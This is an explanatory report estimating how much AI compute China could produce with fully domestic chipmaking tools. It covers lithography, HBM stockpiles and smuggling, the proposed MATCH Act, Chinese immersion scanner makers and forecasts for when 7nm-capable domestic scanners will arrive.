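# How much AI compute could China produce with an all-domestic chipmaking toolchain?

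## What does "all-domestic" mean, and how is AI compute counted?

AI accelerators are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The main exception is in China, where Huawei designs the leading accelerators, the Ascend series, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's leading contract chipmaker, makes a growing share of them.

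Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and several allies have joined it in restricting exports of the machines that make them. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) therefore expects much of China's computing power in the coming years to come from domestic chips, but most of those chips still depend on foreign machines. It is harder to estimate what China could produce using only its own machines, parts, materials and memory. The answer affects how much export controls can achieve and whether a treaty limiting AI compute would need to account for Chinese factories that no outside supplier can shut down.

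### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, is a convenient chip to follow through the factory. Its two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, are each roughly 400 square millimetres. Stacks of memory sit beside them.

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Furnaces grow the silicon as a crystal, and other machines slice and polish it. Separately, a machine called a mask writer uses light or an electron beam to draw the circuit pattern on a photomask, a plate that serves as a stencil. The wafer then enters the fab, the factory where it goes through hundreds of steps (Grunewald and Phenicie, *How AI Chips Are Made*).

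Most of these steps repeat in a loop. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor. A coating machine covers the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine called a scanner projects ultraviolet light through the photomask onto the resist. Developer fluid dissolves part of the resist and leaves a pattern of gaps, through which an etching tool cuts into the film below. At some stages an ion implanter drives small amounts of other elements into the silicon to change how it conducts. A polishing machine flattens the surface with a chemical slurry, cleaning tools remove the residue, and the wafer repeats the loop with a different mask. The early rounds build the transistors and the later ones build the metal wiring that connects them. Inspection tools check the wafer along the way, because an early flaw that goes unnoticed wastes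 all the work that follows.

A dicing machine then cuts the wafer into dies, and electrical testers pick out the ones that work.

Memory is made separately, by companies such as ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker. They make wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in much the same loop. An etching tool then carves deep vertical holes into the silicon, and deposition tools line the holes and fill them with copper. These copper columns, called through-silicon vias, will carry signals between the layers of the stack. Temporary bonding machines glue the wafers to stiff carriers so they don't break when a grinder thins them to tens of microns. After dicing, a bonding machine joins the dies one on top of another. Almost all the main suppliers of stacking equipment listed by Epoch AI are American, Japanese or European: Lam Research and Tokyo Electron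 for etching the holes, DISCO for grinding and dicing, EV Group and Besi for bonding, and KLA for inspection.

During packaging, placement and bonding machines set the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. The interposer lets designers get past the size limit of a single logic die, which is about 850 square millimetres. Manufacturers then run a final test of the package at extreme temperatures and voltages before it goes into a server.

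### Lithography, nodes, yield and memory

The scanner gets most of the attention in this subject because it sets how small the pattern can be. The governing relation is the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest printable feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process. The relevant deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193-nanometre (nm) light. In an immersion DUV scanner, water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer. According to *Lenses and mirrors*, by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the field, an aperture above 1 was impossible without the water, which lets the optics reach 1.35.

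Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5nm light. Most materials, including glass, absorb it, so the scanners use mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Their standard aperture is only 0.33, but wavelength divided by aperture is still about 41nm for EUV, against 143nm for immersion DUV (own arithmetic). At equal k₁, an EUV scanner therefore prints features about three and a half times finer. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners and cannot export them to China. CEIAS mentions reports of partial Chinese prototypes, which are most likely far from working reliably. Chinese fabs therefore use immersion DUV for their finest features, and get below its single-exposure limit with multipatterning, which builds up one dense layer in several passes.

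A process node, such as 28nm or 7nm, is a label for a generation of manufacturing. Smaller numbers generally mean more densely packed transistors, but they no longer correspond to any length on the chip. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with roughly 224 million for TSMC's N3P. The labels are imprecise enough that Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7nm node in one passage and a 5–7nm-class process in another. A scanner isn't tied to a single node either. The Chinese immersion scanner that SMIC began testing in 2025 supports 28nm production, but multipatterning could extend it to 7nm, according to *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025).

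Yield is the share of dies, memory stacks or packages that work. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chip dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Huawei's previous accelerator, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres for the 950 because it expected to rely much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

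High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked DRAM described above. An accelerator can do arithmetic only as fast as data arrives, and HBM delivers that data over a very wide, very short connection. It is also the most expensive component of an AI chip. Designers can use the cheaper kind of memory found in phones instead, but it is much slower.

### Three meanings of "made in China"

News reports call an accelerator Chinese on quite different grounds, and the production figures differ accordingly. Three categories keep them apart.

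**Foreign-tool output** means chips made in China on a production line with at least one imported manufacturing tool, even if the scanner is Chinese.

**Domestic-tool output** means chips made on tools assembled in China, which may contain imported parts.

**Fully domestic output** means chips whose manufacturing tools, critical tool parts, materials and memory are all Chinese. The memory, like the logic, must itself be made with Chinese tools, critical tool parts and materials.

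The Ascend line shows how much hangs on the choice:

| Chip and how it is made | Category |
|---|---|
| Ascend 910C with logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix, as one teardown found | None of the three; the design is Chinese, the silicon is not |
| Ascend 950DT with SMIC logic dies and CXMT memory, both from lines with imported tools | Foreign-tool |
| The same 950DT from lines where every tool is Chinese-assembled but the scanner has Japanese parts | Domestic-tool |
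| The same 950DT after Chinese suppliers have replaced those parts and all foreign materials | Fully domestic |

A buyer could not tell the last three chips apart, but they differ in how a foreign government could stop their production. Production that uses foreign tools is vulnerable to a ban on selling new machines and servicing old ones. Production that uses domestic tools can survive such a ban, but it stalls when imported components run out.

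The third row describes a real dependence. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) named Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the leader of the effort to build these machines. TrendForce (2026) reported the same week that Chinese factories supply most of the parts, but some critical components still come from Japan. A source told Reuters that the machine needed further testing and remained far from matching ASML's. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) reported that by September Huawei was backing domestic developers of critical components. This backing is an attempt to move from the second category to the third.

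All-domestic production also requires domestic materials. Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners need, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Chips made with Japanese resist would not be fully domestic, even if the scanner had no foreign parts.

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by a factor of four, possibly because they define domestic production differently. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 Ascend chips, while *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives about 800,000, based on analysts' estimates. The paper suggests that the department may have counted only chips from China's indigenous supply chain. Alternatively, one of the estimates may be wrong.

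### The H100-equivalent

Analysts commonly measure AI compute in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips, because a new accelerator may do many times the work of an old one. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022.

Speed here means floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A TFLOPS is a trillion of them and a PFLOPS a thousand trillion. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, so the comparison has to fix a number format, and Epoch AI uses FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits. On that basis the H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOPS, or 1.979 PFLOPS. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu gave the Ascend 950DT's speed as 1 PFLOPS at FP8 (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech). The conversion is one division:

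1 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 0.5 H100-equivalents

Nvidia's listed FP8 speed for the H100, 3,958 TFLOPS, is higher than the one used here because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications when the model has enough zeros in the right places. According to a footnote in an early datasheet, Nvidia (2024), the figures halve without sparsity. Using the larger number would make the 950DT look a quarter as fast as an H100 instead of half as fast.

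The 910C does not natively support FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where the H100 reaches 989 TFLOPS. You et al. put the 910C at 780 to 800 TFLOPS, or about 0.8 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). Huawei's newer 950 series therefore counts for less per chip, at 0.505, than the older 910C, which has much larger dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950-series chips in 2026. At these ratios, they add up to about 885,000 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic), close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. That total combines chips of different origin, many with foreign dies or memory, so it does not fit any single output category.

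Peak arithmetic speed does not capture many aspects of a chip's performance, including memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the logic dies. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT and the same score of 0.5, but its memory delivers only 1.6 terabytes per second. The two Chinese chips therefore perform very differently when generating text one word at a time, which requires reading the whole model from memory repeatedly.

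Counting compute this way also leaves out networking. Large models run on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second of link bandwidth for each 950DT, more than double the H100's 900 gigabytes per second. Epoch AI cautions that in Huawei's largest systems, this is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network, and a distant chip may not receive it as fast.

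Nvidia's software, however, is far more mature. Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run on Ascend chips when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them. Software matters even on identical Nvidia hardware, where one test cited by Epoch AI found an almost fivefold difference in output between two programs for running models. So 100,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips probably do less useful work than 100,000 H100s, by a margin that varies with the task. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). Most production estimates still use H100-equivalents, which are adequate for gaps of ten or a hundred times but too rough to compare chips within a factor of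 two of each other.

### The calculation in outline

The estimate of all-domestic output starts with the number of Chinese-built immersion scanners used for logic chips. Multiplying that number by the wafers each scanner can support in a year, and then by the good dies per wafer, gives the supply of logic dies. Dividing this by the logic dies in each accelerator gives the number of accelerators that the logic supply allows. The memory limit is the supply of working HBM stacks divided by the stacks in each accelerator. The lower of the two limits, minus packaging losses, is the number of accelerators that could be made. Multiplying that by the H100-equivalents per accelerator gives total compute.

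In an invented example of the cap, ten scanners that each support 10,000 wafers a year would make enough logic dies for 2.5 million accelerators, at 50 good dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator. If the memory makers deliver 1.2 million working stacks and each accelerator needs four, there is memory for only 300,000 accelerators, and doubling the number of logic scanners would not raise that limit. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, 240,000 accelerators remain, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents at 0.5 each.

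A scanner's hourly speed overstates how many finished wafers it can produce. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* lists 295 wafers per hour for one of its immersion machines, but that counts passes through the scanner, and each wafer needs many passes. Aishengna's first customers are reportedly the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, so accelerators must share the few machines with memory and other products.

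Every other tool in the sequence also limits output. If a Chinese version exists but is slow or scarce, China can make only as many chips as that tool can process. If only foreign companies make a tool, or a critical part or material, fully domestic output is zero however many scanners China builds. By that strict standard, no 7nm-class accelerator could yet qualify as all-domestic, because the scanner itself still needs Japanese components.

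## How much of China's present AI chip output depends on foreign dies, memory and tools?

All of China's known production of AI accelerators depends on foreign tools. In 2026 a large share also depends on foreign memory, which Chinese companies stockpiled before export controls took effect or have smuggled in since. The difference matters for estimating all-domestic output because a stockpile runs out after a year or two of production, while an imported machine keeps producing for as long as someone can maintain it.

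### Stockpiled dies and memory

Many of Huawei's early Ascend dies came from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7nm TSMC wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. The dies can be used in either the 910C, which needs two, or the older 910B, which needs one.

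That stock could have covered two years of production. Patel and colleagues put Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million to make them if one package in five failed (own arithmetic). But SMIC was also making Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. Shipment totals therefore cannot show how many of these Ascends contain dies made in China.

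Memory was scarcer because almost all of it came from abroad. On 2 December 2024, the US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM sales to China and gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, out of 11.4 million in total, according to Patel and colleagues. Other suppliers and routes bring the stockpile to about 13 million stacks. Each 910C takes eight, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

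Some HBM kept arriving after the deadline. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. They believe this trade stopped after they exposed it in 2025, because the companies' revenue returned to normal. HBM may still have reached China by other routes.

The 910C teardown found TSMC logic and Korean memory, which fits this account, but a teardown can't show what fraction of 910Cs contain them. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, so 910Cs made later that year probably have SMIC logic. They also think Huawei still gets networking switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. If SMIC had to make the switches, it would have fewer wafers left for Ascends.

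### What goes into the 2026 estimate

Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate of 1.5 million Ascend units from four supplies of memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with a slower, non-HBM memory
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled foreign HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The 910C figure starts from the 13 million stacks, which hold 16 gigabytes (GB) each. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025 for about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. With 80% of packages working, the calculation runs as follows:

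Huawei's stockpile: 13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB ≈ 166 million GB

Already used: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

Chips from the remainder: 45 million GB ÷ 128 GB × 0.8 ≈ 280,000

If Huawei's assumed share were 70% instead of 80%, the remaining stock would support 150,000 chips instead of 280,000, and at 90% it would support 410,000 (own arithmetic). The 280,000 estimate then rises to 430,000 because Epoch AI assumes smuggled memory went into some of the 910Cs made in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

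The amount of smuggled memory is the most speculative input. Epoch AI takes the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, treats any revenue above a normal level as sales of restricted HBM, and converts it to gigabytes at an assumed $15 each. At $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. Epoch AI describes the result as a scenario, not a point estimate. Smuggled memory accounts directly or indirectly for 230,000 of the 1.5 million units (own arithmetic).

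The two supplies of Chinese memory are uncertain for other reasons. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI infers from the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph that it uses memory similar to that in phones, which CXMT could supply. For the 240,000 950DTs, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all the output of XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker. Its assumptions about how quickly new HBM capacity turns into finished chips reduce its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

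The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This supports Epoch AI's total less than it appears to, because half of that total already comes from a report of Huawei's own plans.

Accelerators with foreign memory make up 34% of Huawei's units but about 44% of its H100-equivalents, because the 910C is faster than the 950 series (own arithmetic). Without foreign memory, Huawei would make 990,000 accelerators, worth about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Three-quarters of them would be 950PRs, which have slower memory. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, add to the national total. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI compute production at 80%, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for China as a whole, including accelerators with foreign memory (own arithmetic).

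### The imported machines

SMIC's production lines run on imported tools, so any chips it makes at 7nm and below depend on them. In what they call a conservative estimate, Patel and colleagues put this capacity at 45,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In their baseline forecast, Ascend dies use at most 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC has so far given most of its advanced capacity to other products, partly because small phone processors yield better than large AI dies.

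Huawei is also building its own fabs. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and Patel and colleagues cite reporting that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. The SMIC figures may therefore omit much of China's capacity that relies on foreign tools.

The most direct evidence of China's reliance on foreign chipmaking tools is sales data that the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. These five companies make an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Chinese toolmakers held 14% of their home market in 2023, mostly outside lithography.

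China also rushed to buy immersion scanners, taking 26% of the units ASML sold in its 2022 financial year, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. These shares of annual sales suggest that much of China's fleet is only a few years old, although they do not give the number of machines now in Chinese fabs.

Export rules mostly shifted China's scanner purchases to an older model. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three best immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. Orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero in 2024, while Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The United States required a licence for the NXT:1980i only when it was going to certain advanced fabs, so other Chinese fabs could buy it freely, supposedly for less advanced chips. The committee and Patel and colleagues agree that the NXT:1980i can make 7nm chips, although the committee adds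 that efficiency and yield seem to be worse.

US companies have also kept selling to SMIC under licence. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 and denied 22. The House Select Committee on the CCP thinks the approved tools were very likely not advanced.

### How long could the machines run without service?

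Scanners need constant maintenance, including a new laser when the old one wears out. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools, carry out preventive maintenance and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing, which it was reportedly upgrading in 2025.

Estimates of how long the machines would last without this support vary widely. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the machines would stop working within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports cutting off service, expects Huawei's existing fleet to become obsolete within a few years. Neither estimate includes a failure rate or an inventory of spare parts.

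ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop suddenly. Most of the field engineers are Chinese, and Chinese fabs could hire them if their employers left. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of some parts, and the Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply lasers. It is unclear whether the two established laser makers, ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, would have to stop deliveries. Chinese companies have also prepared for a cut-off. CXMT, for example, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

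US rules already prohibit Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing tools in China's advanced fabs, yet Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third in 2026. The loss of official American service has evidently not stopped those fabs. Losing service on ASML's scanners could do more harm. Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, so a fab can replace a failed machine with a domestic one, but it has no comparable replacement for an ASML scanner.

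A one-year collapse therefore seems too pessimistic for the fabs as a whole, but a gradual decline in scanner capacity is plausible. If SMIC's output fell steadily from 60,000 wafers per month to zero over one year, it would still process 360,000 wafers. A three-year decline would yield about 1.1 million (own arithmetic). Those wafers would have to serve every advanced product, but China could prioritize AI chips. Any estimate of compute after a complete cut-off has to include these wafers as well as those made with domestic tools.

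### What the MATCH Act would change

The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would attempt such a cut-off. It would give the government 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese facilities it covers. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment directly under the foreign direct product rule, through which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology.

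Two changes in the bill matter most for Chinese output. The first is a nationwide ban on immersion scanners, which would stop a fab from buying an NXT:1980i by saying it was for older chips. Fabs that foreign companies already own and operate in China would be exempt. The second is an end to allied servicing at covered facilities, which include every facility run by SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC, according to a summary by Senate Democrats. Servicing includes software updates and training as well as repairs (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). A later revision softened the bill's limits on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures, but Tom's Hardware reports that it left the limits on immersion scanners unchanged.

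The bill could also affect Chinese-built machines. The U.S. Senate text includes a nonbinding statement of Congress's opinion that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components. A rule based on that statement would threaten output from domestic tools, because China's new scanners still contain Japanese parts.

The 150-day delay before the controls apply is a weakness because it gives Chinese fabs time to stock up on scanners and spare parts. The government could extend the delay once, by up to 90 days, giving them as long as eight months. Samsung's shipments in December 2024 show how much can be shipped in one month. The bill requires officials who want the extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

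ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, objects that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The House Select Committee on the CCP rejects this, noting that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools since at least 2015, before the broad controls, and arguing that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much capital as they can use. The two positions are partly compatible. A ban may do little to increase state funding, but it would give SMIC and CXMT a stronger reason to accept a slow domestic scanner, and toolmakers improve their machines by running them in working fabs.

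The MATCH Act was still not law on 5 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill and pass it before the year-end recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that this link made adoption much more likely and that undoing it was his main priority (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had also announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*). The House passed the defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

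### Which category does each source belong to?

The table applies the three output categories to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. When an accelerator combines Chinese logic with imported memory, only the logic counts as Chinese output.

| Source of output | Units in 2026 | Category | Evidence that could identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR with SMIC logic and, probably, CXMT memory | 750,000 | Foreign-tool | Teardown for the dies; toolmakers' records for the lines |
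| 950DT with SMIC logic and Chinese HBM | 240,000 | Foreign-tool | The same |
| 950DT with SMIC logic and smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Foreign-tool for the logic; none for the memory | Teardown; distributors' revenue |
| 910C with SMIC logic and foreign HBM | Part of 430,000 | Foreign-tool for the logic; none for the memory | Teardown |
| 910C with TSMC logic and foreign HBM | Rest of 430,000 | None | Teardown; TSMC's sales records |
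| Accelerators from lines with only Chinese-assembled tools | None known | Domestic-tool | Inspection of the lines that made the logic and memory |
| Accelerators whose tools, critical parts, materials and memory are all Chinese | None known | Fully domestic | The same, plus suppliers' records for parts and materials |

Teardowns work well for distinguishing TSMC dies from SMIC dies, and Samsung memory from CXMT memory. To estimate each supplier's share, analysts would need to open many chips from different production dates. Teardowns would still not show whether a die's manufacturer used a Dutch or a Chinese scanner.

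Customs data can help show how much China's fabs depend on foreign tools. A long fall in imports of machines and parts while chip production held steady would suggest that fabs were switching to domestic equipment, though they could also be using up a stockpile. Customs records do not show what happens to a machine after it arrives. An NXT:1980i scanner bought for a 28nm line, for example, can also make 7nm chips.

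Toolmakers know more because they keep customer records and send engineers to the fabs. The House Select Committee on the CCP could trace sales to individual Chinese companies only because all five toolmakers cooperated. A servicing ban would cut off much of this information. Once ASML's engineers left, the company would have no regular way to know which of its scanners were still running. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether new Ascend chips were made on old imported machines or new Chinese ones.

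## How many immersion scanners can China build, and how soon?

If Chinese fabs lose ASML's machines and service, they will have to replace worn-out immersion scanners with Chinese ones. As of December 2026, no Chinese immersion scanner is known to make chips for sale. A few are in fabs for testing, and reported plans for 2026 range from five to twelve new machines. ASML deploys about 130 in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

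### The record so far

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to build DUV scanners. In the early 2010s it earned about $50 million from a machine that used 248nm light, then dropped it for lack of interest. Its next machine, the SSA600, uses the same 193nm light as an immersion scanner but without the water, and prints 90nm-class features. SMEE had a prototype in 2011 but has made no commercial sales since, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. But TrendForce reported that SMEE claimed in May 2025 that the machine was in mass production.

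The SSA800 is SMEE's attempt at an immersion scanner for 28nm chips. In December 2023 one of the company's shareholders announced that SMEE had built such a machine, then promptly deleted the announcement. Tom's Hardware reports that no fab has deployed the SSA800. According to a post on the Chinese financial site East Money, cited by TrendForce, SMEE said at a trade fair in March 2026 that a customer was in the final stage of validating the machine.

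SMEE is further along in older kinds of lithography. In November 2026 it exhibited models of two new scanners in Shanghai. According to company figures reported in 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), Chinese suppliers make more than 90% of the key components, the machines are available more than 92% of the time, and fabs have run over 10 million wafers with them. If they are right, Chinese fabs now trust domestic scanners with real production, which AI Futures Project still thought in June that SMEE had failed to achieve. But both machines are dry scanners that use longer wavelengths, 248nm and 365nm, and can print only a chip's coarser layers. The 90% figure, which DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) repeats, therefore does not directly apply to immersion scanners.

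Company claims in this field deserve some skepticism. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Chinese firms and local governments win funding and recognition by exaggerating their progress.

Yuliangsheng, a company founded in Shanghai in 2022, makes the immersion scanner with the best evidence behind it. The company is a spin-off of the toolmaker SiCarrier, which reportedly has ties to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine and aimed to use it on a production line from 2027. The newspaper compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, a design from 2008. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines to fabs by the end of 2025, but Tom's Hardware notes that there is no official confirmation.

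### Five machines, or twelve?

On 27 July 2026, The Information first reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners and planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 (*China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*). Two state-owned shareholders set up the company, Aishengna, in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. Aishengna has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to Reuters' source, and company records show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng (Reuters, via The Straits Times).

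Sources disagree about whether the first five machines had reached customers by late July. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered them. This is probably a mistake, because only days earlier The Information and Reuters, each with its own sources, had described the deliveries as still to come. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) also reported that five was the production plan for the whole year and that delays at local suppliers were already slowing the work. Later coverage establishes only that SMIC and other fabs have bought Yuliangsheng machines and are testing them. It is unclear how many of the five had arrived by early December.

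In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng expected to produce 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026. Adding these to Aishengna's five could count some machines twice, since Aishengna has reportedly absorbed Yuliangsheng's team. According to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, nobody has confirmed either account of how the companies relate. The 12 could also include prototypes or dry DUV scanners. Five is the safer figure for new immersion scanners in 2026, and 12 is a reasonable upper limit.

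All these machines belong to the domestic-tool category at best. Besides the Japanese parts, Yuliangsheng's scanner reportedly uses projection lenses from Germany's Zeiss.

### From prototype to 7nm production

"Mass production" in the July headlines meant building scanners, not using them to mass-produce chips. A scanner has to pass through several stages before it adds to the supply of AI chips.

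| Stage | What the scanner must do | Chinese immersion scanners in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Print a usable pattern | Reached |
| Validation in a fab | Run test wafers while engineers measure speed, accuracy, defects and breakdowns | Under way at SMIC and on Huawei's lines |
| 28nm production | Print chips for sale, month after month | None known; SMIC's goal is 2027 or later |
| 7nm production | Do the same with several precisely aligned exposures per layer | None known |

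Engineers are refining the machines while SMIC and Huawei test them on relatively simple chips. According to All About Industries, besides fine resolution, a fab needs steady throughput, few defects, precise overlay and high availability over long periods. Aishengna has not published figures for any of these last four requirements.

Overlay is the main obstacle to moving from 28nm to 7nm. At 28nm, the scanner can print a layer in one exposure, so an overlay error shifts the whole layer slightly relative to the one below. At 7nm, multipatterning can place the lines from a second exposure in the gaps left by the first. A small shift then makes one gap too narrow and the next too wide, which can ruin the chip even if each exposure was sharp. ASML's current flagship immersion scanners achieve an overlay of 2.5nm. The best Chinese dry scanner on a 2024 government list achieved 8nm, according to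 Tom's Hardware, and the 248nm machine that SMEE sold to the science ministry in December 2025 has a specification of 15nm.

### A forecast based on ASML's history

In June 2026, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, worked with The Substrate to estimate when China will pass the last stage in the table. Their milestone is large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7nm production. They measured how long the rest of the world took to reach it and added that interval to a date in China's history.

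The industry-level method starts from the beginnings of DUV lithography and uses SMEE to represent Chinese industry. The product-level method matches China's best machine to an old ASML model and assumes that China will take as long as ASML did to advance from that point. AI Futures Project judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be similar to ASML's 2007 machines.

| Method | Interval outside China | Chinese starting point | Result |
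|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, earliest | First DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7nm production (2018): 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Industry, latest | ASML's first 248nm scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7nm production (2018): 27 years | SMEE's first 248nm scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| Product, earliest | ASML's 2007 machines to its 7nm-capable NXT:1980Di (2015): 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
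| Product, latest | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7nm production (2018): 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

The midpoint is 2035 for the industry method and between 2034 and 2035 for the product method. The latest of the four results, 2038, is also the year in the headline of James's July article on Aishengna.

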